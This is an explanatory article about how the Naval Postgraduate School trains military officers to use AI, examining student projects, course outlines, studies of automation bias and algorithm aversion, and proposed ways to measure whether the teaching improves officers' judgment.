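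One way to estimate the uncertainty in a neural network's answer is to train ten copies and see how often their answers differ, which takes ten times as much computing. A single GPU can still handle this for the small networks that students usually train in class. The rack makes the most difference to a student who wants to change a very large language model or study its internal calculations, so it widens the choice of thesis topics more than it changes the courses.

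### Building, directing and distrusting AI

Building a model, directing the people who build it, and knowing when to distrust its results take different skills, and Maj. Nickolas Mohr's thesis involved all three. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG*, Mohr wanted a program that could determine from the logs of simulated cyberattacks whether each attack had succeeded. Real logs were scarce, so the team generated artificial ones, partly with language models. They trained their model on 75% of the data, tested it on the other 25%, and compared real logs, artificial logs and mixtures of the two.

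A builder has to know how to do this. An officer in charge of such a project can leave the programming to others but should ask whether the test logs were real, because a model can do well on artificial logs and fail on real ones.

Capt. Stephen Steckler, one of the first five Marine Corps AI fellows, used language models to automate part of the cybersecurity testing of new equipment. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* gives the system's overall accuracy as 93.3% but does not break the figure down. As with forecasts of rare storms, high overall accuracy can hide many misses, so an officer deciding whether to adopt the system would need separate figures for misses and false alarms.

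NPS does teach students about these questions. Its three-day *Artificial Intelligence (Short Course)* covers which projects suit AI, how to test it and how to manage it. Students in the AI master's program study how an attacker can fool a model. Mathias Kolsch, a computer scientist at the school, wants them to understand what the school's *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs* calls "the risk of trusting its output".

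The Naval Postgraduate School's *Harnessing AI Course* outlines a series of 21 video lectures, the broadest treatment of the subject. Certificate students take the series, and it is also part of the refresher quarter for the master's degree. Pugh lectures on targeting and Owen on intelligence. The ethics lecture covers the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, and the question of whether countries will fight more wars if AI makes war cheaper.

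Parts of the outline could teach officers to trust AI too little. It describes machines that can "carry on intelligent conversations" as well beyond current understanding, although service members talk to such machines on GenAI.mil every day. The lecture on human-machine teams uses the example of chess, where people working with computers once beat the best computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. A person adds something only by having information the machine lacks, such as an order that arrived by radio or a local custom that explains why a crowd has gathered.

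### Deciding faster and still checking

Owen wants graduates to evaluate the limits of AI and apply it ethically, and Paparo wants them to decide faster while keeping their own judgment. These aims conflict when checking the AI's output takes time. The school's announcement of the degree says that teams of people and machines must "continuously shrink" the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

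*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command already used an AI-assisted system called Maven in the war against Iran to give commanders in minutes information that once took hours or days.

For example, an officer who receives 120 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has six minutes to check each one. If AI raises the number to 1,200, the officer has 36 seconds. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong in both cases, the officer has to find 60 errors instead of six.

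Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly aviators. The operators usually relied on the automatic settings, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

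### Who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds per picture and could not see the whole plane clearly. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer.

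The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a one-day workshop could make officers rely on AI more without making them better at checking it.

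The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was correct. The sample also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the fall to 16% depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to the data.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

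Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that the cadets' education helped, but their analysis gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI was the reason. Once they accounted for whether a person was a cadet, background in AI made no measurable difference. The cause could be other military training, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

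The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1%. This result is doubtful because the study seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The study counts 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 that should have had AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

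Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in real operations, because people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while a targeting system may show its recommendation first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when the automated advice was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because people stop checking.

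A larger study with military participants found more aversion than bias. The researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a close copy of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The participants were especially reluctant to follow the AI when many civilians might die. When the system explained its recommendations, they became less averse and considered the advice more carefully. Whether their reluctance was a mistake depends on how often the system is right, because it is good judgment to refuse a doubtful recommendation to bomb a crowded building.

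Studies of mid-career American officers, the group that NPS teaches, are rarer. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey described imaginary AI systems with different features to find out which features affected the officers' trust. The results are useful for designing systems, but officers who say they would distrust a system may still follow it when they are tired.

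### What the Pentagon asks of its officers

Pentagon leaders want officers to use AI much more. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to DVIDS's *Naval Postgraduate School Provides AI Workshop for NAVSUP WSS*. The Secretary had already told personnel to use AI "every single day". Six days before the Monterey ceremony, Barrett (2026) reported in *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* that the Department of the Navy had its own strategy.

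An older rule on human judgment, the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do. Kahn and colleagues still cited the directive as US policy in May 2026. But it applies to weapons, and much of the AI that NPS graduates will encounter only advises the person making a decision.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the broader, US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It says that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and does not say how well an officer should perform, so NPS has to set its own standard.

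### How to tell whether the teaching works

The most direct measure is to test students before and after the course, using an AI that is sometimes wrong. Suppose students classify 40 aircraft as friendly or enemy, and the AI's advice is right for 30 and wrong for 10. The table shows invented results for one student.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
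| Rejected right advice | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Correct answers | 30 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The student has become much better at resisting bad advice but worse at the job, so anyone who tested only for automation bias would have judged the course a success.

The school should repeat the test under different time limits to show how much accuracy its students give up for speed. It should also include some cases without AI help. Augier and Porchia warned in *AI in Military Education* (November 2026) that people who hand their thinking to AI may lose skills or never develop them. A fall in students' unaided scores during the course would show that this is happening.

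Eleven students are too few for a firm result, since one or two people could change the average. NPS could combine several years, add the certificate students, and compare them with officers studying other subjects. Instructors could also plant errors in the AI tools used in a hackathon or wargame without announcing it, then record who notices and how long it takes. NPS does not appear to have published results from either test. It reports "strong feedback" on its executive course, but satisfied students may not have learned to catch errors.

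The jobs graduates go on to hold would show whether the Navy uses what they learned. Edwards reported that Naval Information Forces is identifying jobs for graduates of the new degree, the first of whom should reach the fleet in 2027. NPS could then publish how many of them work with AI after one year and after three. So far it publishes individual success stories, such as that of Mohr, who became the data and AI officer of a Marine logistics group less than two months after graduating. An outsider cannot tell from one story whether that is typical.

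Mohr is now building a tool that compares the people and equipment a mission needs with those a unit has. The tool has little to do with cyberattack logs, so it is evidence that the education was useful, but not that anyone has used the thesis. The school could measure use by counting the theses and projects whose software someone other than the author still uses a year later. The Marine Corps has a software team that could turn the fellows' prototypes into finished products, but the Naval Postgraduate School reported only that this might happen. The school publishes many of its theses, but apparently doesn't publish how many of them the fleet has used.
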